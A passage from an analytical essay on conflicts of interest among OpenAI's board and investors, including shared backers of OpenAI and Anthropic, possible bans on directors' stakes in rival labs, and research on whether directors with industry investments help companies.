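At least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer that used PitchBook data on private investment. They include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. OpenAI had about 230 investors and Anthropic about 300, so roughly 40% of OpenAI's investors also own part of Anthropic. Together the two labs have about 435 different investors.

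WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* (2026) made a similar count in June and found about 90 shared investors. The list included Greylock, Hoffman's firm. NDTV reported that at least 13 of the 31 investors Anthropic named in a fundraising announcement around that time also had stakes in OpenAI. The true overlap may be larger, because private investments are hard to track. But some of these investors bought their shares second-hand from employees or earlier backers, and may never have dealt with the labs' managers.

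Venture capitalists used to avoid funding direct competitors. A firm would typically buy a large stake in one start-up and put a partner on its board. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) described backing both sides as once taboo. Sound Ventures, an early exception, had already invested in OpenAI when it became interested in Anthropic around 2023. A person familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the firm first got permission from both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

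In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity or Glean. Altman later said in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI hadn't barred anyone from investing in competitors, but that investors who received its confidential information would lose access to it if they made "non-passive" investments in a competitor.

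Whatever OpenAI asked of its investors, at least a dozen of its direct backers joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026). One was Sequoia, which had backed OpenAI since 2021. The labs weren't in a good position to insist on loyalty because they needed so much money. OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion by September 2026 and Anthropic more than $130 billion, whereas Facebook raised $2.4 billion before going public.

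The condition Altman described is sensible for investors, who can hold shares without seeing a lab's plans, but it wouldn't work for directors, who need to see those plans to supervise the lab.

A fund with equal stakes in two labs can still have a conflict of interest. It gains nothing when a customer moves from one lab to the other, but it would gain if the labs competed less fiercely on price. Suppose the fund owns $1 billion of each lab, and avoiding a price war would make both labs 5% more valuable. The fund would gain $100 million, and the labs' customers would pay for it. A charity that wants everyone to benefit from AI should be wary of that interest too.

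Ordinary savers are also acquiring shares in the labs. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's lab xAI earlier that year, had raised $75 billion in June. Index funds and workplace retirement accounts will hold Anthropic shares over time (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). Most of these savers already had a small indirect interest through Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

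### Directors of Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

Large technology companies have kept directors whose firms invest in their competitors. Andreessen, Doerr and Hoffman, the three directors Meyer wrote about in 2023, were all still on the same boards at the start of 2026.

Meta nominated Andreessen for another year in April, and its board again called him independent. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) says the board considered Meta's 2025 purchase of WaveForms AI, because Andreessen's venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owned part of it, and decided that this didn't interfere with his judgment. The board's explanation didn't mention the firm's investments in Meta's competitors, which had included OpenAI and Mistral AI. Berger, the Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies write proxy statements to meet the requirements of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which doesn't require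 them to discuss competitive conflicts.

Andreessen also sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee, which the board created in June 2025. The committee has four members and reviews Meta's plans for technology, partnerships and new lines of business. Its papers would be very useful to someone who invests in AI start-ups.

Alphabet's case is milder. Alphabet nominated Doerr again in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) still described him as chair of Kleiner Perkins. In 2023, Alphabet told shareholders that Kleiner Perkins and Google's venture arm both owned part of Viz.ai, a medical imaging company. The disclosure rules required Alphabet to consider this shared investment, but not Kleiner's stake in Together AI, a Google competitor.

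Microsoft disclosed more about Hoffman because in March 2024 it licensed technology from Inflection, a company he had co-founded, and hired Suleyman and most of the staff. The licence was reportedly worth $650 million (GeekWire, 2026). In its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for that year, Microsoft said that Hoffman was on Inflection's board, and that Greylock and a separate company connected to him each owned less than 10% of Inflection. If Inflection had passed all $650 million to its shareholders, a 10% owner would have received $65 million.

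Microsoft's notice disclosed that Hoffman stayed out of the parts of board and committee meetings that reviewed the Inflection deal. That was better disclosure than Meta gave in 2023 when it bought Within, the virtual-reality company. But before the deal, Inflection had competed with Microsoft's Copilot while Hoffman sat on both companies' boards. Microsoft called him independent throughout, and the notice didn't discuss how it had handled his role at a competitor.

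Microsoft's shareholders didn't seem to mind, and re-elected Hoffman in December 2025 with 99.07% of the vote, according to Microsoft's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results* (2025). A conservative shareholder group had campaigned against him for three years, but largely over his political activities. Berger said in 2023 that competitive conflicts weren't generally "top of mind for shareholders".

Hoffman is now leaving Microsoft's board anyway. He told the company on June 2, 2026 that he wouldn't stand for re-election, and Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) said he had no disagreement with management over the company's operations, policies or practices. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026) quoted a video in which he said he needed to get back to "founder mode" at Manas, a start-up that uses AI to discover drugs. He remains a director until the annual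 meeting, which Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) said would be on December 8.

Hoffman stayed on Microsoft's board for more than three years after leaving OpenAI's, with many of the same investments, so his departure from Microsoft doesn't prove that the company came to see those investments as a problem. His long tenure there is evidence that a large company can function with such a director, but outsiders can't know whether the conflict harmed Microsoft, and the same conflict would be larger at OpenAI.

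### What the US government lets its officials own

The federal government has spent decades deciding which investments are too small or too spread out to matter. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch officials from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed rules, allows exceptions. These are the main limits that have applied for most of the past two decades:

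| What the official owns | When the official can still take part |
|---|---|
| A diversified mutual fund, including a broad index fund | Always, whatever the amount |
| Funds that concentrate on one industry | If they total no more than $50,000 |
| Listed shares in a company directly involved in the matter | If worth no more than $15,000 |
| Listed shares in a company that the matter affects but does not directly involve | If worth no more than $25,000 |
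| Listed shares in companies affected by a general policy | If worth no more than $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all of them |
| Shares in a private company | No small-holding exception |

The exception for diversified funds addresses the most common objection to a ban. It lets officials keep a million dollars of retirement savings in index funds and still work on cases about Microsoft or Anthropic. A lab could copy the exception almost word for word.

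The dollar limits are less suitable. They apply to employees throughout the executive branch, most of them on ordinary government salaries, and $15,000 would be trivial to most people who could join OpenAI's board. A lab might reasonably choose $100,000. But it should probably keep the stricter treatment of private companies, since they have no daily share price and their value can increase a hundredfold.

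Section 208 is also a recusal rule, so officials can usually keep a larger holding if they stay out of the matters it affects. Some agencies ban ownership. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, forbids many of its employees from owning shares in the drug companies it regulates. A ban at OpenAI would be closer to the FDA's rule, since the decisions of both organisations constantly affect the fortunes of a small set of companies.

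Officials also have more reason to comply than directors would, because breaking section 208 is a crime. A lab could remove a director who broke its rule, but it would mostly have to trust what the director disclosed.

### Writing the ban

A lab that wants to ban its directors from holding stakes in rivals has to define "rival". "AI company" is far too broad, since most software companies now sell something with AI in it. "Frontier lab", meaning a developer of the most capable general-purpose models, is narrower but still needs a definition. A lab could use the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

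Hoffman's case shows why that would be risky. Inflection said it trained its second model in late 2023 with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A ban with the California definition would therefore have let Hoffman stay on OpenAI's board, even though he had co-founded a competing chatbot company. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will also start to include companies far behind the frontier. A lab could more simply publish a list of competitors and update it every few months.

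#### Percentages and dollars

The size limit could be a percentage of the rival or an amount of money. Percentages are common in company law, but they work badly for companies this valuable. Some well-known venture firms own as little as 1% of Anthropic, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). Anthropic's listing could value it at $2 trillion, according to the New York Times in September, which would make 1% worth $20 billion. At that valuation, a ban on owning more than 5% would allow an individual to hold up to $100 billion.

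A dollar limit has the opposite problem when a company is young. The co-founder of a three-month-old lab might own half of it, with shares worth almost nothing on paper, and have a stronger interest in its success than any investor in Anthropic has in Anthropic's. So a lab should exclude founders and officers whatever their shares are worth, and use a dollar limit for everyone else.

#### Looking through funds

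Funds are probably the hardest part, because a partner in a venture firm may own no shares in a rival personally. Take a $1 billion fund that puts $50 million into a competing lab, and suppose the stake triples in value:

1. The stake is now worth $150 million, so the fund has gained $100 million.
2. The firm's partners receive 20% of the gain as carried interest, which is $20 million.
3. A partner who is entitled to a tenth of the carried interest gets $2 million.

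This assumes the rest of the fund breaks even. If the fund's other investments lost $60 million, the total gain would be only $40 million, and the partner would get $800,000. If they lost more than $100 million, the partner would get nothing. Even then, the partner would still have an interest in the rival, because a larger gain there could bring the fund back into profit.

By comparison, someone with $1 million in an index fund that has 2% of its money in the same lab has a $20,000 stake in the lab, and gains $40,000 if that stake triples in value. The venture partner gains fifty times as much without having put in any of the $50 million. Unlike the index investor, the partner can also help decide which companies the fund buys and may advise them.

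Some funds hold only one company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures raised $750 million from many smaller investors through a fund set up to buy more of Anthropic. Someone with $1 million in such a fund has about the same interest in Anthropic as someone with $1 million of its shares, apart from fees. A ban that exempted all passive fund investments would allow these holdings, so the exemption should cover only diversified funds.

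How large a role someone has in managing a fund also matters. A junior employee at Sequoia may have no carried interest and no say over investments. A sensible ban would cover only people who share in a fund's profits or help choose its investments.

#### Families

Federal law treats the interests of an official's spouse and minor children as the official's own. It does the same for the interests of a general partner, and of any organisation where the official is a director or employee. This is presumably one reason Christiano, who works for the government, has to stay out of its work on OpenAI. Brothers, sisters and adult children don't count under section 208.

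Former OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He left OpenAI's board that year. A ban that did not cover spouses would have let him stay while his wife helped run a rival company.

It is harder to decide whether a ban should cover siblings. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, is on Meta's board. In October 2026, Microsoft nominated his brother John, Stripe's president, to its own board (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*). The brothers co-founded Stripe and run it together, so they probably talk about business more than many married couples do. But a rule that covered every sibling would also cover siblings who haven't spoken in years. A lab could require directors to disclose their siblings' large stakes without automatically disqualifying anyone for them.

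#### Past investments and ways to remove a conflict

A director who sold their shares in a rival last year no longer profits from its success, though they may still have friends there and know its plans. Federal ethics rules generally ask officials to be careful about matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving. A lab could use a similar waiting period for former founders and officers of rivals, though ordinary investors who have sold all their shares probably don't need one.

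A retired venture partner is different, because carried interest can continue for years after retirement. Whether it creates a conflict depends partly on when the fund invested. Vélez was a partner at Sequoia before founding Nubank in 2013, and Sequoia now backs both OpenAI and Anthropic. But both labs were founded after Nubank, so any carried interest from funds that had finished investing by 2013 would not depend on either lab.

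Selling is the cleanest way for a director to remove a conflict, and it became easier for Anthropic shareholders when the company's shares began trading, though early shareholders often have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell. Tax is another obstacle, since a Californian who sold $10 million of shares that had cost almost nothing could owe about $3.7 million in federal and state tax. Federal officials can postpone the federal tax on a sale that ethics rules require if they reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds. OpenAI's directors cannot, although many of them would have to pay the tax eventually anyway.

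Politicians often propose blind trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. A blind trust does little at first, because a director who puts $10 million of Anthropic shares into one knows what it holds. Under the federal rules, the original shares still count as a conflict until the trustee has sold them or they are worth less than $1,000. A trustee also can't easily sell a venture partner's carried interest, because it depends on a contract between the partner and the firm. So a blind trust is useful mainly for preventing new conflicts after the original shares are gone.

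### Three versions of a ban

To see how much the wording matters, take three bans that OpenAI could adopt:

- **A total ban** would exclude anyone who owns any part of an AI company, including through a fund.
- **An investor ban** would exclude anyone who helps manage a fund that owns part of a competing frontier lab, or who directly owns more than $100,000 of one.
- **An insider ban** would exclude only the founders, officers and directors of a competing frontier lab, and anyone who owns more than 5% of it.

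The total ban would exclude Hoffman as he was in early 2023, and D'Angelo, who runs Quora and has invested in Cerebras. It would also exclude Taylor, who co-founded Sierra, and almost certainly any bank chief executive with ordinary savings. Even a professor whose only investment was an index fund would be excluded, because the fund would own Microsoft and Nvidia. So would anyone on Microsoft's board, because in 2024 Microsoft required its directors to own shares worth at least three times their basic annual pay of $360,000, or about $1.1 million.

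The other two bans lead to different results only in some cases. Both would have excluded Hoffman in 2023 if OpenAI had treated Inflection as a frontier lab, because he had co-founded it and was a general partner at Greylock, which had incubated it. If OpenAI hadn't counted Inflection, the insider ban would have let him stay, and the investor ban might have too, depending on what else Greylock owned at the time. Today the investor ban would exclude any Greylock general partner, because Greylock has invested in Anthropic. Neither ban would have addressed Hoffman's main stated reason for leaving, which was that Greylock was funding OpenAI's customers.

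D'Angelo and Taylor could stay on the board under both narrower bans, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. Quora and Sierra sell products that rely on AI models, but neither company is a frontier lab. Either director could still have bought shares in Anthropic or another lab privately, without any public record.

Read literally, the investor ban might exclude Vince as someone who helps manage a fund. He is chief executive of BNY, a bank whose asset management funds will probably own Anthropic shares now that they are listed. The same problem could affect Ogunlesi, whose firm belongs to BlackRock, one of the largest managers of index funds. An exception for diversified funds would solve most of the problem, but OpenAI would still have to ask whether either firm also had a large private stake in a competing lab, and whether the director had any say over it.

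| Person | Total ban | Investor ban | Insider ban | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman in early 2023 | Excluded | Excluded, if Inflection counts as a frontier lab | Excluded, if Inflection counts as a frontier lab | The exact size of his interest in Inflection at the time |
| D'Angelo | Excluded | Can stay, on known facts | Can stay, on known facts | The size of his Cerebras stake, and whether he owns part of a competing lab |
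| Taylor | Excluded | Can stay, on known facts | Can stay, on known facts | His private investments besides Sierra |
| A bank chief executive | Almost certainly excluded | Depends on how the ban treats the bank's own funds | Can stay | Personal investments, and the bank's private stakes in labs |
| A professor with only an index fund | Excluded | Can stay | Can stay | Nothing relevant, if the fund really is the only investment |

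Real AI professors tend to have more complicated finances than the one in the table. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems. Under the total ban he would have to leave the board, even though Gray Swan is not a frontier lab.

Any estimate of how many people each ban would exclude is a guess. Anthropic has about 300 investors. If each has ten people who choose investments or share in the profits, the investor ban would exclude about 3,000 people because of Anthropic alone. Including xAI, Mistral and other labs would increase that number, though many of the same firms invest in those labs too. The insider ban would exclude far fewer people, about 200 if ten competing labs each have twenty founders, officers, directors and large owners.

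The investor ban would exclude three thousand people, including partners at many of the best-known venture firms, but they are a small part of the technology industry, and OpenAI has only eleven directors. The ban wouldn't exclude all of OpenAI's investors, since about 135 of the 230 don't appear in PitchBook's data as backers of Anthropic. The other 95 or so back both labs, and a venture firm among them would have to sell its Anthropic shares before it could nominate one of its partners.

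The insider ban seems too weak to solve the problem by itself. Someone with a 2% stake worth $1 billion in a competing lab could stay on OpenAI's board with no restriction except recusal. The investor ban would prevent that with fairly modest drawbacks. Based on public information, it wouldn't clearly remove any of OpenAI's current directors, although full disclosure of their investments could change that.

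Neither of the narrower bans would affect Altman's stake in Helion, because Helion sells power and doesn't compete with OpenAI. OpenAI would need a separate rule for stakes in suppliers and customers. Extending the ban to stakes in every supplier and customer would exclude far more people, including the chief executives of most large companies that pay for ChatGPT.

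## Whether boards need directors who invest in AI

Barring everyone who helps manage a fund with a stake in a rival lab would make perhaps 3,000 people ineligible for OpenAI's board. How much that matters depends on whether other people have the same knowledge. Albergotti thought Hoffman's experience was hard to replace and might have saved OpenAI from its crisis eight months after he left.

### The firing of Altman in November 2023

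By November 2023 OpenAI's board consisted of Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. On November 17 the last four removed Altman and Brockman from the board and fired Altman as chief executive, and OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The four had told almost nobody beforehand, and Brockman said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew. Brockman was not at the meeting, according to Fan and Nguyen.

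Within a day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On November 20 Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Brockman, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, with a new board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The directors did handle the firing badly. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and they seem not to have expected almost the entire staff to side with Altman. An investor who had watched several companies replace a founder would probably have asked who would leave with Altman and what Microsoft would do. But the letter is poor evidence that the firing itself was wrong, because OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion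 at the time and employees with equity had a lot to lose from a long fight over who ran it.

Semafor suggested only that Hoffman could "possibly" have stopped the firing. If he had stayed and nothing else had changed, the board would have had seven members, and the four directors who backed the firing would still have been a majority, so he would have had to change one of their minds. On the earlier board of nine, the four would have needed a fifth vote. But Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman who ran for president, all left that board the same year.

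Altman had been trying for months to add directors. If OpenAI had filled the three empty seats with almost anyone, the four directors who removed him would have needed more votes, and somebody might have asked harder questions about what would happen next. This is a good argument for keeping board seats filled, which a lab can do while banning investors in its rivals.

The board also had members who knew the technology business, including D'Angelo and Sutskever, who both took part in removing Altman. The employees proposed Taylor and Hurd as new independent directors, and neither was a venture capitalist.

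The directors' reasons for the firing seem to weaken the case for an investor on the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. As an example, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI had set up. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. His other start-up investments also worried some directors, so undisclosed interests helped cause the crisis that Hoffman might have prevented.

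A venture capitalist on the board might have asked early on who legally owned the fund, but he might also have been less concerned by the answer, since venture capitalists routinely own parts of many start-ups. And if Altman was withholding information the board needed, a director with enough stature to protect him would have weakened the charity's oversight.

### Directors who know the industry

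Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2012), in *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards*, used the employment histories of independent directors at 1,528 companies between 2000 and 2009 to test whether industry experience helps. Having at least one independent director with industry expertise was associated with a 4.6% higher company value. Companies whose boards had more expertise also had more research spending, more patents, and more citations of those patents. Expertise made no difference to how well acquisitions turned out.

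Successful companies may simply attract better directors. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* tried to get around this problem by examining how share prices moved when directors died. The sample had 688 appointments to S&P 500 boards from 2005 to 2010, and the deaths of 200 directors who held 280 outside seats. Prices responded better when the appointed director had industry experience, and worse when such a director died. But the paper could not rule out that companies and directors had chosen each other for reasons that also explain the result.

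Faleye and colleagues measured industry expertise by the jobs directors had held, not the shares they owned, so a retired chip executive who had sold every share would still count as an expert on the chip industry. They mention that Hewlett-Packard once described Andreessen to its shareholders as "a recognized industry expert and visionary". Andreessen had co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s, so he would have known the industry well even if he had never started a venture firm.

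Boards with industry expertise were also less likely to fire a chief executive after poor profits or share returns. Faleye and colleagues see this as the patience that innovation requires, since new ideas often fail at first. Patience could be a drawback for a charity trying to supervise a powerful chief executive. But the finding is about tolerance of bad results, and gives little evidence of what these directors would do if they thought the chief executive had misled them.

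Antitrust law mostly keeps a competitor's directors off a company's board, so companies can look for directors in neighbouring industries instead. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, studied directors who were also officers or directors of companies in the firm's supplier or customer industries. These directors increased the firm's value and return on assets, especially where the firm had trouble getting information about those industries. They also seemed to help firms handle shocks, get financing, and shorten the time cash was tied up in the business.

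A lab that needs years' worth of chips could clearly use such a director. But Dass and colleagues warned that directors from actual or potential suppliers and customers bring conflicts of interest and may leak a company's secrets to its rivals. Each also takes a seat that could go to somebody with other skills. The directors in the study held posts in the related industry, and a small stake in Cerebras would teach D'Angelo much less about chip supply than running a chip company would.

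### Investors with stakes in several competitors

The best evidence for Albergotti's view comes from start-ups. Between 2000 and 2016, eight states, including Delaware, began allowing the advance waivers that let venture capitalists back several start-ups in one industry with less legal risk. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) uses data on about 15,000 start-ups from 1995 to 2018 to compare those incorporated in these states with those incorporated elsewhere. After the change, start-ups incorporated in the eight states became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another start-up in the same industry.

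They then used this increase to estimate how a shared investor affects a start-up. Start-ups with a shared investor raised about 1.14 more rounds of funding, compared with a median of two rounds for all start-ups. They were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to go public, compared with an average of about 6%, and 12.5 points less likely to fail. Start-ups with no venture capitalist on the board gained little or nothing from a shared investor. The benefit therefore seems to come from directors who carry knowledge between companies, as Albergotti would have expected of Hoffman.

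These effects are very large, and Eldar and Grennan acknowledge that something else may have changed along with the laws. Shared investing already seemed to be rising before the laws changed. Two start-ups in the same industry also may not compete. *Anticompetitive Directors*, a law review article on people who serve on competitors' boards, notes that Eldar and Grennan don't show that the start-ups sharing directors were competitors.

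The order of the investments may matter too. Leccese found that start-ups did better if their investor had already backed another company in the same line of business. The company backed first tended to do worse, unless both investments came in the same year, and the harm grew as competition within the investor's portfolio increased. Sequoia invested in OpenAI before it invested in Anthropic.

Shared investors sometimes shut down the weaker of two competing projects. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied drug start-ups whose investors had also backed a competitor. When one start-up fell behind, the shared investors held back its project, withheld money and steered the start-up towards other research. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the sample covered 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, at 481 start-ups with 764 venture capital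 backers. About 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor.

By 2012 the venture firm NEA had invested in two Boston companies, Intarcia and Rhythm, that were both testing obesity drugs. Rhythm reached phase 2 trials first. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which abandoned its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. When a shared investor pulls out, other venture firms often don't replace the money.

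Society may gain from this, because companies waste less on duplicate research. But the effects were also stronger where there was already less competition, which suggests that investors were partly trying to give the surviving drug more market power. In either case, an investor with a stake only in Intarcia would have had reason to object to a director whose firm also owned part of Rhythm.

Directors with seats at two firms in the same industry are common among large public companies. In *Horizontal Directors*, Nili (2020) counted 2,180 of them at S&P 1500 companies in 2016, or 49% of all directors with more than one seat. Under a much narrower definition of an industry, the share was 11.3%. In *The Peculiar Case of Horizontal Directors*, Nili (2023) put it at 10.8% in 2019. So almost nine in ten directors with several seats had no such close overlap, and companies evidently still wanted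 them.

Researchers disagree about how these directors affect innovation. Poberejsky (2023) found that when companies shared a director with a competitor, the quantity of their innovation rose by 17% and its quality by 30%, and that losing such a director cut returns by 3 percentage points. The suggested explanation is that shared directors steer companies away from each other's markets, so customers may be worse off.

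*Common Ownership Directors* (Eldar, Nili and Xu, 2025) found nearly the opposite at American public companies from 2000 to 2019. Companies that shared a director had more similar products, and their markups (how far prices exceed costs) were about 2% to 3% lower. They spent less on research and produced fewer patents that drew on technologies new to them, though their total number of patents didn't clearly change. A lab can't be confident that sharing a director will increase innovation, because two studies found effects in opposite directions.

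*Anticompetitive Directors* found 2,309 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors, in data on both public and private companies. About 65% of these directors led investment funds. The article opposes the practice but concedes that some emerging industries have so few experts that the benefit to early-stage companies of sharing them might outweigh the harm to competition. OpenAI might have been such a company in 2015, but it is now one of the most valuable private companies in the world and has much less trouble attracting directors.

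### What carries over to a charity

None of these studies examined charities. They measured success by company value, profits, patents, funding rounds or stock market listings, and the OpenAI Foundation exists for a different purpose. The Foundation still needs the company to survive, and its stake would be worth much less if the company were badly run. A director who can recognise a bad contract is therefore useful to the charity too.

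Help with raising money is less valuable to OpenAI than to the start-ups that Eldar and Grennan studied. A third funding round can decide whether a small company survives, whereas OpenAI has already raised enormous sums. Its charity might sometimes prefer the company to grow more slowly. If the board delayed a dangerous model and this lost the company a funding round, the delay would count against the board in this kind of research, even if it was right for the mission.

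The drug research is a better argument for shared investors at a charity than at an ordinary company. If OpenAI had to keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer lab, an investor with shares in both labs would lose less than one who owned only OpenAI shares, and might be the first to propose stopping. But NEA dropped Intarcia after the company fell behind. If AI investors chose the same way, they would back the leading lab even if the one behind it was more careful.

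Venture investors also have a deadline that charities don't, because they typically aim to return their own investors' money within ten years, according to a ProMarket article about the drug start-up Acerta. Acerta planned to develop a drug for autoimmune disease, but its investor pushed it to work on cancer first. That investor had also invested in a competing cancer drug, so the deadline may not have been the only motive.

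Close attention from investors doesn't reliably help a start-up, even commercially. In *How Does VC Specialization Backfire in Startup Experimentation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that venture capitalists with small, focused portfolios interacted more with their biotech companies, but those companies progressed more slowly through clinical trials, tended to drop projects and were less likely to go public.

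### Which kinds of experience require AI investments

A lab's board needs several kinds of experience, and OpenAI's directors got most of theirs from jobs, not from owning shares in AI companies.

| Experience | What it helps a board do | OpenAI directors who have it | Conflicts that tend to come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a company | Judge managers and replace a chief executive | Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince | The director's company may buy from the lab or compete with it |
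| Raising capital | Negotiate with investors and prepare a stock market listing | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | The director's firm may finance rivals or manage funds that own them |
| Technical safety | Judge whether a model is safe to release | Kolter, Christiano | Researchers may have start-ups, or shares from an earlier job at a lab |
| Public office | Deal with governments and foreign spies | Nakasone, Christiano | Later work for technology or defence companies, or secrets learned in office |

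Altman also knows a lot about start-up investing, so the board would still have someone who understood it if outside investors were banned. The board could hardly rely on him on questions about his own conduct or investments. For most other purposes, though, a company planning one of the largest stock market listings in history probably needs bankers more than start-up specialists.

Technical safety expertise matters most for stopping a dangerous release, and directors don't gain it by investing in AI. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gained it as an academic researcher. But AI labs are the obvious customers for his security-testing start-up, Gray Swan AI. If Gray Swan sells to OpenAI, he has a stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers, and if it sells to Anthropic, he has a reason to stay on good terms with a competitor. Either conflict could be minor, but it would be easier to judge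 if OpenAI published which labs Gray Swan works for and which decisions Kolter stays out of.

Nakasone learned how foreign governments steal secrets as head of the National Security Agency, without needing to be an investor. That knowledge is valuable to a company whose models those governments might want to steal. But retired officials that senior can work for many technology and defence companies, so a lab should ask about their outside interests as carefully as it would ask about an investor's.

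Christiano has experience in safety research and government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2026, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. People can reasonably disagree with that number, but very few investors could examine a lab's safety evidence as well as he can.

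Paul Christiano's outside ties are mostly to nonprofits and the government. According to his website, he is executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to understand the internal workings of AI models. He was once on the board of METR, which evaluates labs' models and began as a project of his centre, but according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, he is no longer affiliated with it. Until 2024 he was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so he would have learned about a rival in that role without sharing in its profits.

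The government job raises a similar problem, because Christiano may have learned confidential information about other labs' models while evaluating them. His recusal from evaluations limits what he learns in future, but he would still have to keep anything he already knows from OpenAI, even when it was relevant to a decision he faced.

As a former employee, Christiano might also own shares in OpenAI, though neither the OpenAI Foundation's announcement nor his own statement mentions whether he does. Such shares would give a member of the safety committee a reason to want models released, even though they wouldn't give him a reason to help a rival. A ban that covered only investments in rivals wouldn't apply to them.

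### Advisers, observers and former investors

Boards can also hire advisers instead of adding directors who invest in AI. The directors who fired Altman could have asked a retired venture capitalist, under a confidentiality agreement, how employees and Microsoft were likely to react. An adviser needs to see only the papers relevant to one question, while a director sees nearly everything. But advisers know the company less well, and directors can ignore them. The board would also have to choose and pay the adviser itself, because someone who hoped for more work from Altman would have a reason to advise against firing him.

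An adviser with investments in rivals would still have a conflict of interest, and the coin experiment suggests that the board might not discount the advice enough. The board could ask two advisers with different interests.

Making the investor a nonvoting observer would help less. The investor would lose the vote but still hear much of what directors hear, so most of the risk that secrets will reach a competitor would remain. An observer can also influence a discussion by speaking.

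Former investors are probably the best substitute. They keep what they learned about hiring executives, settling disputes between founders and negotiating with large shareholders. Once they have sold their stakes and given up their carried interest, they no longer profit from a rival. Faleye and colleagues' finding about company value applies well to them because it was based on past jobs. Vélez, a former Sequoia partner, is one example at OpenAI.

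Some of this knowledge goes out of date. Vélez left venture capital two years before OpenAI existed, so he learned little at Sequoia about how today's AI start-ups raise money. A partner who retired last year would know more, but might still be collecting carried interest. An active investor would know even more, including what other start-ups are building and whom they are trying to hire. But much of that is confidential, and an investor who shared it with OpenAI's board would be betraying the companies it came from.

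## Who decides whether a director is independent

Any rule on outside investments requires someone to review each director's finances and decide whether they create a conflict of interest. At OpenAI, the board does this for its own members. OpenAI has called every director except Altman independent, but as of September 2026 it had not published the standard it used.

### How the test changed

OpenAI's earliest public rules covered directors' stakes in OpenAI itself. When it set up its for-profit partnership in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at a time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission, such as how much to pay out to investors. By 2023, OpenAI's website described its independent directors as holding no equity in OpenAI.

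That test was narrow but easy to apply, because it depended only on whether a director owned part of OpenAI. It didn't cover directors' other investments, so D'Angelo could pass it while running Quora.

The test became much broader on October 27, 2025, the day before the restructuring closed, when OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Employees and managers don't qualify, nor does anyone who, in the board's opinion, has a relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment".

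An "interest" could be a stake in a rival, a supplier, a customer or OpenAI itself. The memorandum doesn't single out OpenAI shares, so a director could now own some and still count as independent if the board saw no problem. OpenAI has replaced a test that outsiders could in principle check with one that covers far more but depends on the opinion of the director's colleagues.

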